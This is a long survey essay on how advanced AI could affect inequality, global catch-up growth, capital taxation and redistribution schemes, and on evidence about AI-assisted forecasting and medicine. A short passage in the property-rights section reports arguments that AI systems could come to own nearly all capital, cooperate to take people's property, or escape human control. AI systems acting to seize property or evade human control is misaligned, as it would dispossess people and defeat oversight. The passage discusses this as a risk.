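Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers with little equipment, so importing machines and production methods raised output quickly. If machines could replace workers, having many workers would no longer be an advantage. Trammell and Patel conclude that each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals might help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of those in South Africa.

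Robot factories might still move to poor countries for the land and sunlight. But a factory in Mali owned by an American fund would add to Mali's output without raising Malians' incomes much, unless the government taxed it or Malians owned the land.

History gives some reason to worry. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post by the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, notes that Britain was about 5 times as rich per person as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich today. The Industrial Revolution eventually benefited the whole world, but it spread so slowly that the gap is still much wider than before.

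*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note for that post, models a more hopeful outcome. As automation becomes cheaper, growth speeds up, and poorer economies follow the leaders at a fixed lag. The income gap can still widen. Leaders 20 years ahead of a poorer country are 1.5 times as rich if they grow by 2% a year, and 6.7 times as rich if they grow by 10%. But the poorer country still reaches each of the leaders' income levels 20 years later. To benefit fully, its people would need to own enough of the machines or receive a share of the income in some other way.

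AI could also help poor countries before full automation. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* argues that they can benefit without building trillion-dollar models of their own if they adapt AI to local languages and institutions. But *The Next Great Divergence*, from the United Nations Development Programme, warns that many low-income countries still struggle with basic electricity and broadband, while six economies in Asia and the Pacific have more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms between them.

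*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* proposes that rich countries could share computing power or data, access to AI systems, or part of the proceeds. Access would help poor countries while people's work still had value. After full automation, computing power and money would help more than access, because they would give poor countries capital or income from capital.

### Does inequality matter amid plenty?

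Ben Thompson's *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, replies to the essay. He argues that if machines can do every job, they can do it for everyone, so it may not matter who owns them. But the owners of machines that could feed everyone might choose not to. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital*, a post on the debate, that people with no wages and no capital would starve even if food were cheap, unless someone gave them money.

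Thompson also expects people to keep finding work. In 1810, 81% of the American population worked in agriculture. Two centuries later 1% did, and people had moved into jobs that nobody could have imagined. He thinks people will keep paying for art, companionship and podcasts because they come from a human. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that the past is a good guide. Industrial machines replaced physical work, and people moved into work that needed intelligence. If AI does that work too, there may be no other kind of work for them to move into.

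Patel's answer to claims like Thompson's, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that demand for sports and restaurants would not hold back the growth of capital elsewhere. He and Thompson could both be right. Suppose output grows to fifty times today's level, people spend a fifth of all income and invest the rest, and 30% of their spending pays for human work. Wages would be 6% of income (0.2 × 0.3), and owners would receive the other 94%. But those wages would be three times today's output, or five times today's total wages if workers now receive 60% of output, so many people would earn a good living.

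Patel and his critics also disagree about whether such a gap would be wrong if nobody were poor. Thompson thinks happiness depends largely on how people compare themselves with others, but objects that Trammell and Patel rely on envy and leave out people's desire for human company and human work. According to Mowshowitz, Patel later stressed that he finds the inequality itself hard to justify, and would object to the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page owning galaxies even if everyone had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz would happily accept that arrangement if he could enjoy his share in peace. He cites a review of many studies, published in *Nature*, which found that economic inequality does not in itself mean poor wellbeing or mental health. That evidence comes from existing societies, none of which has had an income coefficient anywhere near 0.95.

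Mowshowitz takes the political objection more seriously, because very rich people can turn wealth into power. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how ownership could become concentrated even without differences in saving. Governments desperate for growth and worried about foreign rivals could exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. Those companies could then buy up energy, logistics and other industries. This outcome depends on advanced AI staying expensive and hard to copy. If competitors could match the leading systems cheaply, customers would get more of the gains.

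### Would property rights survive?

Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but he thinks it is absurd to assume that people would stay in control of far more capable machines, remain the main owners of capital and keep the same legal rights while everything else changes. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it, and that if they could not, they would struggle to do business. He adds that even if AI systems respected one another's property, they might cooperate to take what people owned.

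Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such powerful AI under the property law of 2025. He considers a loss of human control more realistic, but adds that if abundance did arrive, people's ideas about property would probably change greatly. Such a change could help or harm people without capital. For example, voters might decide that nobody should own a galaxy.

Trammell and Patel ask what would happen if capital drove growth and Piketty's account of inequality held, but they do not claim that property rights are certain to last. Their essay is therefore a poor forecast of the distant future but a useful warning about the path to it. Strong property rights, which many people expect to protect them after AGI, could produce extreme inequality. Weaker property rights would not necessarily help the poor either, because whoever was strong enough to ignore the law would decide who got what.

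### The case for and against a global capital tax

The tax that Trammell and Patel favour is close to Piketty's own proposal. They give two reasons why automation should make redistribution easier, as long as democracy lasts. The more important one is that governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard and start companies, and these incentives would matter less if machines did the work. The other is that people tend to see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair than inequality from work. The tax would also spread ownership, and with it some political power. A tax on land and minerals would be hard to avoid, since land can't be moved abroad, but it would do less because it could raise no more than the small share of income that those resources earn.

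The tax would slow growth. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest half, so the economy grows by 10% a year. A 40% tax on this income leaves them with 12%. If they still reinvest half of what they keep, and the recipients of the revenue spend all of it, growth falls to 6%. After 30 years the economy is 5.7 times its original size, compared with 17.4 times without the tax. Trammell and Patel think limiting inequality would be worth a loss of growth this large. The loss would be smaller if the recipients saved some of the revenue.

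Owners could also avoid a tax by moving their capital. When machines multiply quickly, they can do this by building the next machines elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new capital in the other. The lower-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade at a 5% return, but within a year at a 100% return. Robot factories would need no local workforce, and some might operate at sea or in space.

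In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that workers would pay for the tax even if every country applied it. Savers who cannot get the after-tax return they want spend their money instead of investing it. The capital stock then shrinks until the pre-tax return covers both the tax and the return savers want. With less equipment, workers produce less and earn less. The more easily machines can replace workers, the more the capital stock shrinks.

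A small example supports this. Suppose output is (0.5√K + 0.5√L)², where K is capital and L is labour, fixed at 1. Savers need a 30% return to compensate for depreciation and waiting. An annual tax of 5% on the value of capital raises the required return to 35%.

| | No tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 25 | 6.25 |
| Output | 9 | 3.06 |
| Wages | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 0.31 |

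Workers lose about 0.6 in wages and the tax raises about 0.3. They would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

The result depends on the return savers require. In this example, extra capital always earns at least 25%, however much capital there is. If savers required only 20%, they would never stop investing, and labour's share would fall towards zero. A tax that raised the required return to 24% would slow the growth of capital without stopping it. Albrecht doubts that returns could stay high enough forever. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year as better versions replace it, so if savers want another 3% for waiting, the return would have to stay above 33%. He therefore thinks capital's share could settle at 70% or 80%. But power stations and buildings last much longer than chips, so the required return on capital as a whole could be far lower.

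If labour's share did approach zero, workers would have little left to lose from lower wages. Mowshowitz argues that output would then be so large that a very small tax could let everyone live comfortably. Such a tax would not stop the largest fortunes from growing.

A tax on spending has some of the same advantages with less harm to growth. In an addition dated 3 January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat tax on consumption, paid back equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a simple model where capital drives growth, but they object that ownership would still become concentrated. Taxing large inheritances might do less harm than taxing capital during people's lives, because about half of what people leave behind is unplanned. Mowshowitz replies that if AI had cured ageing, there might be few inheritances to tax.

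None of this supports a heavy capital tax today. Albrecht warns that it would hurt workers for as long as their wages matter, and Mowshowitz thinks California's proposed wealth tax would drive technology companies out of San Francisco. But waiting is risky too. Trammell and Patel warn that a country that attracted most of the world's new capital could soon outgrow all the others combined, after which the others could no longer force it to cooperate. Governments could prepare without raising taxes now, by keeping shared records of who owns capital and agreeing how far labour's share of income would have to fall before a common tax began.

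## Proposals for sharing the gains

Governments that tax capital to fund redistribution must still decide who receives the money, in what form, and when payments start. Companies, economists and campaigners have proposed many schemes. Governments may have to choose one before they know how many jobs AI will replace, so a good scheme should do little harm if people keep working.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies on four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across different economic scenarios, and feasibility. Jacobs and Imas are economists at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute. The criteria can conflict. A monthly payment raises welfare immediately but leaves people dependent on whoever sets the amount. Company shares can give their owners a vote, but may take decades to provide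 enough income to live on.

### A negative income tax

A research paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 policies on jobs, welfare and taxation, in scenarios that range from mild disruption to an economy without human work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated system of several agents did the evaluation, so the result is closer to a structured opinion than to evidence that the strategy works.

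The economist Milton Friedman popularised the negative income tax in 1962. People with low incomes receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned:

payment = $12,000 − 0.5 × earnings

Someone with no earnings receives $12,000. Someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 and has $17,000 in all. The payment reaches zero at earnings of $24,000, and people who earn more pay tax.

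A universal basic income (UBI) pays everyone the same amount, whatever they earn. A UBI of $12,000 with a 50% tax on earnings would leave each of these people with the same amount of money as the negative income tax, though the government would pay out more and collect more back. The negative income tax requires up-to-date information about incomes, because someone who loses a job in March can't wait for next year's tax return.

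The scheme is appealing when the future is uncertain because spending adjusts automatically, without a politician having to declare that AGI has arrived. If 10 of every 100 adults have no earnings and the rest earn more than $24,000, the scheme costs $120,000 per 100 adults. If 60 have no earnings, it costs $720,000. But the cost rises just as wages, which provide much of today's tax revenue, disappear. The withdrawal rate also matters as long as people work. A rate of 25% would give them more reason to earn, but the government would then pay people who earn up to $48,000.

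### Anthropic's plan by unemployment rate

Anthropic (2026) links its proposals for the United States to the unemployment rate.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, eventually for all working-age adults; wage insurance; retraining | Government, perhaps with shares from AI companies |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance; monthly relief for people who have used it up; rules to slow the loss of jobs | Mostly government |
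| Above historical peaks | Income support at a common minimum; possibly UBI, public wealth funds or shares for workers | Possibly taxes on capital gains, consumption or AI use |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less. American evidence suggests that it can pay for itself, because people return to work and pay tax sooner, but Canadian and German studies are less encouraging. The investment accounts would do little for anyone who loses a job soon. A deposit of $1,000 at birth, growing by 5% a year after inflation, would be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts grow slowly and argues that this is a reason to start early.

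The plan is most detailed for mild disruption. For the worst case, Anthropic lists candidate policies but says it is not yet ready to advocate any of them. It also warns that some early measures could backfire if work disappeared for good. For example, tax credits for companies that keep their staff would tie income to employment when people might need income that doesn't depend on a job.

The unemployment rate is a weak trigger because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario of "major permanent job displacement" in which all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Unemployment rises by only two percentage points, while the share of adults in the labour force falls by four. Starting from 4.5%, unemployment would reach 6.5%, well below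 Anthropic's second level. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, participation and labour's share of income, but gives no thresholds for them.

### From Altman's land tax to a public wealth fund

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an "American Equity Fund" in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land. Every adult citizen would receive cash and shares from the fund. Altman estimated that after a decade it could pay $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults. This would require taxable companies and land worth about $135 trillion (250 million × $13,500 ÷ 0.025), and they were worth about $80 trillion when he wrote.

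OpenAI's proposals of April 2026 include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. They also include heavier taxes on capital, trials of a four-day week without loss of pay, and a safety net that expands automatically when measures of job loss pass a set level. They are less specific than Altman's plan about who would pay how much. Altman has become less enthusiastic about basic income. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, quotes him as preferring "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates".

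*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks such schemes by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. With a UBI, citizens' only control is voting for politicians who will tax the owners. With a public wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can vote on how companies behave and still receives dividends if they move abroad. With universal basic capital, each person owns shares directly. An extreme version would fit some machines with switches that let their owners turn them off, much as workers can go on strike.

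People could use a UBI to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that governments should hand out capital instead of cash. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons to hand out capital. Many people might save too little or invest badly. Widespread ownership might protect everyone from domination by a few owners. And a large fund can buy into private companies that aren't open to small investors. But a fund that owned much of the economy would give great power to whichever government controlled it.

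### The Windfall Clause

A windfall clause is a binding contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of any profits above a set share of world output, for the benefit of humanity in general. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute developed the idea in 2020. Companies have to sign early, while such profits look unlikely, because they then expect to give up little by signing.

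In an illustrative schedule, the company gives 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company with profits equal to 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion. That would be a very large sum for a charity, but only about $31 a year for each person on Earth.

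The clause would need no new tax and could help people in countries that have no AI companies to tax. But it binds only the companies that sign it, and they might move profits to a subsidiary or ask to renegotiate. OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that companies would keep such a commitment. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26%, which may be worth a great deal but doesn't entitle it to all returns above a set level.

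### Cheques from Musk, tools from Zuckerberg

In a post that Rajan quotes, Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, calls for "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheques. Musk has also claimed that there will be no poverty and so no need to save. Everyone could have a high income if output grew enough, but the slogan includes no amount, tax or starting date. Advising people not to save is also risky because, if work were fully automated, those without capital would depend entirely on that cheque.

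Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, supported exploring UBI in a speech at Harvard in 2017. In July 2025 he argued for spreading the technology itself, so that everyone would have a "personal superintelligence" to pursue their own aims. He contrasted this with a future in which central systems do all the work and people live on handouts.

Giving people a personal AI would help most while human work still has value, since a good tool can make a small business or an inexperienced worker more productive. If machines could do everything, a personal AI would earn its owner little unless it had computing power, and richer people could buy far more of that. Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power to use, sell or donate. A share that people can sell is a form of capital, so it would still provide an income if nobody needed their work.

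### Jobs instead of cash

A job guarantee offers paid public work to anyone who wants it. Kasy and Lehner (2026), in *Welfare for the 21st century*, point out that it has much in common with UBI. Neither depends on a person's work history or requires officials to check whether someone is looking for a job.

Americans may prefer guaranteed public jobs to a universal payment. In a survey of 12,000 people that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% chose guaranteed jobs as the best way to provide income if machines did almost all paid work, and 31% chose a monthly payment to every adult. As a precedent, two federal programmes in the 1930s each employed about 3 million people, out of a labour force of about 50 million. Building work now needs more skill and equipment than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest jobs caring for children and older people, which many families want but cannot afford.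 The jobs would need to be useful and not just a condition for getting paid, and useful jobs would be harder to find as robots improved.

The schemes differ most in what would happen if work did not disappear.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | If most people keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | Taxpayers | People with low incomes | Earnings below a limit | Few people claim, so the cost stays low |
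| Musk's high income | Federal government; no tax specified | Everyone | A decision by Congress | Very expensive, since workers receive it too |
| Altman's 2021 fund | Large companies and landowners | Adult citizens | The calendar: it pays every year | It still pays, but less than he forecast if companies grow slowly |
| Anthropic's plan | Mostly government | Mostly displaced workers | The unemployment rate | Accounts and training go ahead; the rest waits |
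| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Humanity in general | Enormous profits | It pays only if profits are enormous anyway |
| Zuckerberg's tools | AI companies and their users | Anyone with access | None | This is where the tools help most |
| Job guarantee | Government | Anyone who wants a job | A person applies | Few people apply |

### Alaska's dividend

The Alaska Permanent Fund is the longest-running public wealth fund that pays cash to residents. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into the fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay, including children. Recipients don't have to be poor or out of work.

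Alaska first planned to pay more to people who had lived there longer, but the US Supreme Court struck down the plan in 1982. For more than three decades the state then followed a formula that paid out about half of the fund's five-year average earnings. This ended when oil prices fell. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature must approve the payment each year, regardless of what the formula gives.

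Since 2018 the state has also used the fund to pay for public services. It can withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and politicians argue over how to split the money between dividends and schools and other services. Alaska has no personal income tax, so a larger dividend usually means less money for the rest of the budget. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a payment for energy costs, but $1,000 in 2025. The old formula, which is still in state law, would have paid more than $3,500.

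The fund holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. The constitution protects the principal but not the dividend, which politicians have cut. A national fund would need rules that protect both the principal and the dividend.

A national fund that paid every American $12,000 a year would have to be far larger than Alaska's. At a 5% annual withdrawal rate, it would need $240,000 per person, or about $82 trillion for 340 million people. That is more than the entire US stock market was worth at the end of 2025. Alaska could build its fund from oil royalties because the state owned the oil. The federal government does not own the AI companies, so it would have to tax them, buy shares or persuade them to give some away.

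### What $12,000 a year would cost

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the 340 million US residents would cost $4.08 trillion, or 12.8% of the country's annual output of about $32 trillion. Federal taxes now raise around 17% of output, so the payment would use about three-quarters of that revenue. Dynan and colleagues estimate that a larger payment of $15,000 would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

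These are gross costs, and many people would pay some or all of the money back in tax. The government could also offset some of the cost by replacing existing benefits, but those go mainly to poor, elderly or disabled people. Spreading the same money over everyone would leave many of those people worse off.

If output were five times as large, $160 trillion at today's prices, the same payment would take 2.6% of it. However, a fixed $12,000 would fall from 13% of average output per person to under 3%. That might be enough for cheap goods, but not to compete with richer people for land. Keeping the payment at the same share of average output would mean raising it to $60,000, which would again take 12.8% of total output. Owners might also reinvest most of what the machines produce. If they reinvested four-fifths, the $12,000 payments would equal nearly 13% of the output left for people to consume.

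The government would also need taxes that apply to the new income. Dynan and colleagues assume that extra capital income going to the richest fifth of households would be taxed at about 15%, compared with 25.9% for those households' income as a whole. In their scenario of major job displacement, the productivity boost is twice as large as in a milder scenario where the gains go to both wages and capital, yet it reduces federal debt by the same amount.

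If output rose fivefold and all of the extra $128 trillion went to capital, a tax of only 15% would raise about $19 trillion, more than four times the cost of the payments. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates that AI must become five to six times as productive as existing automation before its profits could fund a basic income of 11% of output, with no additional taxes and no new jobs. Raising the public share of those profits from 15% to about 33% would halve the required productivity.

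Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend taxing economic rents, which are returns above the minimum an investor would accept. If a data centre earns 30% and its builders would have accepted 8%, a tax on the other 22 points doesn't stop them from building it. In practice it is hard to tell how much they would have accepted, especially when most risky projects fail. Another option is to tax consumption, for example through a national value-added tax, which all 38 OECD members (mostly rich countries) have except the United States. If AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, a tax on what people consume would raise too little, and Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments might then have to tax computing power.

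### Why cheap payments might still stop

A payment that costs 2.6% of output is affordable, but someone still has to agree to make it. Workers have bargaining power because they can strike and because governments need their taxes and skills. Trammell and Ho describe the common worry that democracy and the welfare state grew partly because industrial economies depended on ordinary people. If owners no longer needed workers, and the state got its revenue from a few companies, recipients would have little to bargain with except their votes, and their payments would depend more on whether those votes still counted than on the size of the economy.

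Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Every developed country makes large payments to people whose work has little market value, including the disabled and the elderly. But elderly people have some protection that future recipients might lack. Dynan and colleagues note that Americans regard Social Security pensions as something workers have earned. People who never had the chance to work could not make that claim, though they might establish another, such as a right to a share of the nation's wealth.

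Owning shares is more secure than depending on a yearly budget vote, but a government can also change the law on shares. Alaska cut its dividend even though it is a working democracy where nearly every voter received the payment. Payments would be safer if a constitutional rule set the amount, the fund were managed independently, and people held some of the capital themselves.

### What the companies stand to gain

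AI companies have reasons to support redistribution besides generosity. People who expect to share in the profits may be less likely to demand strict regulation or the break-up of the companies. Amodei has argued that billionaires should support a good version of progressive taxation, because otherwise "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". Accounts that hold shares in AI companies would also give millions of voters a financial interest in those companies' success.

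Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) says that taxes on computing power or AI output deserve serious study, even though they would reduce the company's revenue and profits. But it lists those taxes among ideas for a more disrupted economy, while faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would help Anthropic now, are among its policies for nearly all scenarios. In 2026 Anthropic announced $350 million for economic research and a fellowship programme. This could pay for valuable trials, but it comes to about one dollar per American.

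*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that redistribution designed by AI companies cannot work, because people affected by a change usually have to extract a new social contract from the powerful. History partly supports this. Otto von Bismarck introduced German social insurance from above in the 1880s, but largely to weaken a growing socialist movement. The companies' ideas may still be good. Their offers are most credible when they specify a rate, a date and a way to enforce payment, and Altman's 2021 plan came closer to this than most later proposals.

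### What governments have enacted

The United States has tried cash payments mostly on a small scale. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026) counts more than 250 guaranteed income pilots over the past decade, in 40 states and the District of Columbia. The pilots gave people regular, unrestricted cash, but nearly all were temporary and none covered the whole country.

Opponents of basic income are organising too. *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That* (Santens, 2026) describes RAISE US, an organisation that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched as an alternative to UBI. It also describes a white paper on "RISE" pilots that former House Speaker Paul Ryan has promoted. Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects that the pilots would restrict what people can buy and monitor their behaviour every week.

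Congress has gone further with capital accounts. A 2025 law invests $1,000 in index funds for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Anthropic wants to extend these accounts to adults and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies directly. For now, the accounts are far too small to live on, and today's workers get nothing from them.

The United States came closest to adopting a negative income tax in 1970, when the House of Representatives passed President Nixon's plan to guarantee an income to families with children, but the Senate did not pass it. In 1975 Congress created the Earned Income Tax Credit. Like a negative income tax, it pays people through the tax system, but only if they have earnings, so a worker who lost all employment to a machine would eventually lose the credit too.

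## Forecasters and doctors advised by AI

Step 5 of the optimistic argument is that AI advice improves people's choices. Researchers can already test this by giving AI assistants to people whose mistakes they can measure. Forecasting provides a clearer test than medicine because researchers can eventually compare each forecast with what happened. In medicine, they often have to rely on other doctors' opinions about whether a decision was right.

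### An experiment with 991 forecasters

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, recruited members of an online research panel in November 2023 and asked them to forecast six numbers for December, including how many migrants would reach Europe by sea that month and how many commercial flights would operate worldwide on New Year's Eve. After the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or did not use their AI assistant, 991 participants remained.

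Each participant had to consult one of three chatbots but could ignore its advice:

- The "superforecasting" assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models. Its instructions described the habits of superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts), such as starting from how often similar events have happened before.
- The "noisy" assistant was the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and neglect such past frequencies.
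- The control group's assistant was an older, weaker model with instructions not to give forecasts.

The table shows the average errors, so lower numbers are better. One unit is the standard deviation of the control group's errors on a question.

| Assistant | Individual error, all six questions | Individual error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median forecast without the Bitcoin question |
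|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Noisy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, errors were 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower with the noisy assistant. An early version of the paper gave 23% for both, and people still quote that figure. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites it as an improvement in superforecasters' accuracy, but the participants were ordinary panel members.

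The disputed question was about Bitcoin's "hash rate", the number of calculations that the network's computers perform each second. The correct answer was so large that many people were wrong by several orders of magnitude, and some may have given the price of a bitcoin in dollars instead. People with the noisy assistant happened to give much higher numbers, which were closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the noisy one by 29%. The researchers excluded the question only after seeing the results, so it is uncertain whether good advice helped more than bad advice. People with either assistant made smaller errors than the control group, with or without the question.

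The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, because the researchers wanted all three groups to put in similar effort. They therefore measured the advantage of a strong model that gives numbers over a weak one that doesn't. They acknowledge that people with no assistant might have done better, though they think this unlikely.

The noisy assistant's helpfulness is also odd, because when the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated migrant arrivals by 471% and the month's output of AI papers by 322%. They suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most people have no idea how many flights operate in a day, so even a poor estimate keeps them from guessing wildly. If so, people who know the subject should gain less. The researchers found no difference between more and less skilled forecasters, but they judged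 skill from only a few quick questions.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

AI systems working without human help now forecast about as well as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. A score below zero means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

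Bots do well in open contests too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026, including first place. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since begun working with an AI forecasting company.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, and that one ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update them, whereas they normally work in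 teams and revise often. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it uses superforecasters for client work, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters, reliably beat those prices. The Metaculus results are better evidence of parity because the people and the bots forecast in the same season. However, *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, notes that human forecasters use language models too, so the bots may have been competing against some professionals who were using AI.

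Parity on standard questions is not enough for AI to tell people what to do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how many people would die if a government did or didn't make a vaccine compulsory. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. For example, if voters tend to throw out governments during recessions, a poor economy will often follow an opposition victory even though the opposition didn't cause it.

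AI progress is also hard to forecast. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize.

People can still add information that AI lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that was slightly less accurate than prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with market prices gave better results than the prices alone. It seems to matter that people and AI forecast separately. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), two older models became 17 to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

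A more accurate forecast can also lead to a worse result for the person using it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a bakery business where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. Someone still had to decide how much waste to accept to avoid empty shelves.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

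The largest early test of a language model in everyday medicine took place at Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to check the clinician's entries in the patient's electronic record. It showed a green light if it found no problem, a yellow light if it had advice, and a red light if it found a possible danger. Clinicians had to read red-light warnings before continuing, but they always made the final decision.

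*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers from Penda and OpenAI, who randomly gave some clinicians an AI decision-support tool and compared 39,849 patient visits across 15 clinics. Independent physicians then examined the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, by the reviewers' standard, about a third of visits without the tool involved a diagnostic error and more than half involved a treatment error.

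The reviewers saw only the records. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, which may have made their care look better than it was. This could explain part of the largest improvement, a 32% drop in history-taking errors.

The study shows that AI advice changed what clinicians did, but it neither proves nor rules out a benefit to patients' health. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, researchers would need to follow up about 24,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

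The tool's benefit depended heavily on how Penda introduced it. At first, clinicians with AI Consult left about as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it. They left fewer only after Penda coached its staff and tracked how they responded to red warnings. Clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which their first entries set off a red warning fell from about 45% to 35% over the study.

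### Colonoscopy without the AI

Colonoscopists may have had the opposite experience. They look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who have become used to this help perform without it.

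The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they used AI in only some examinations, and they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 done without it. The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

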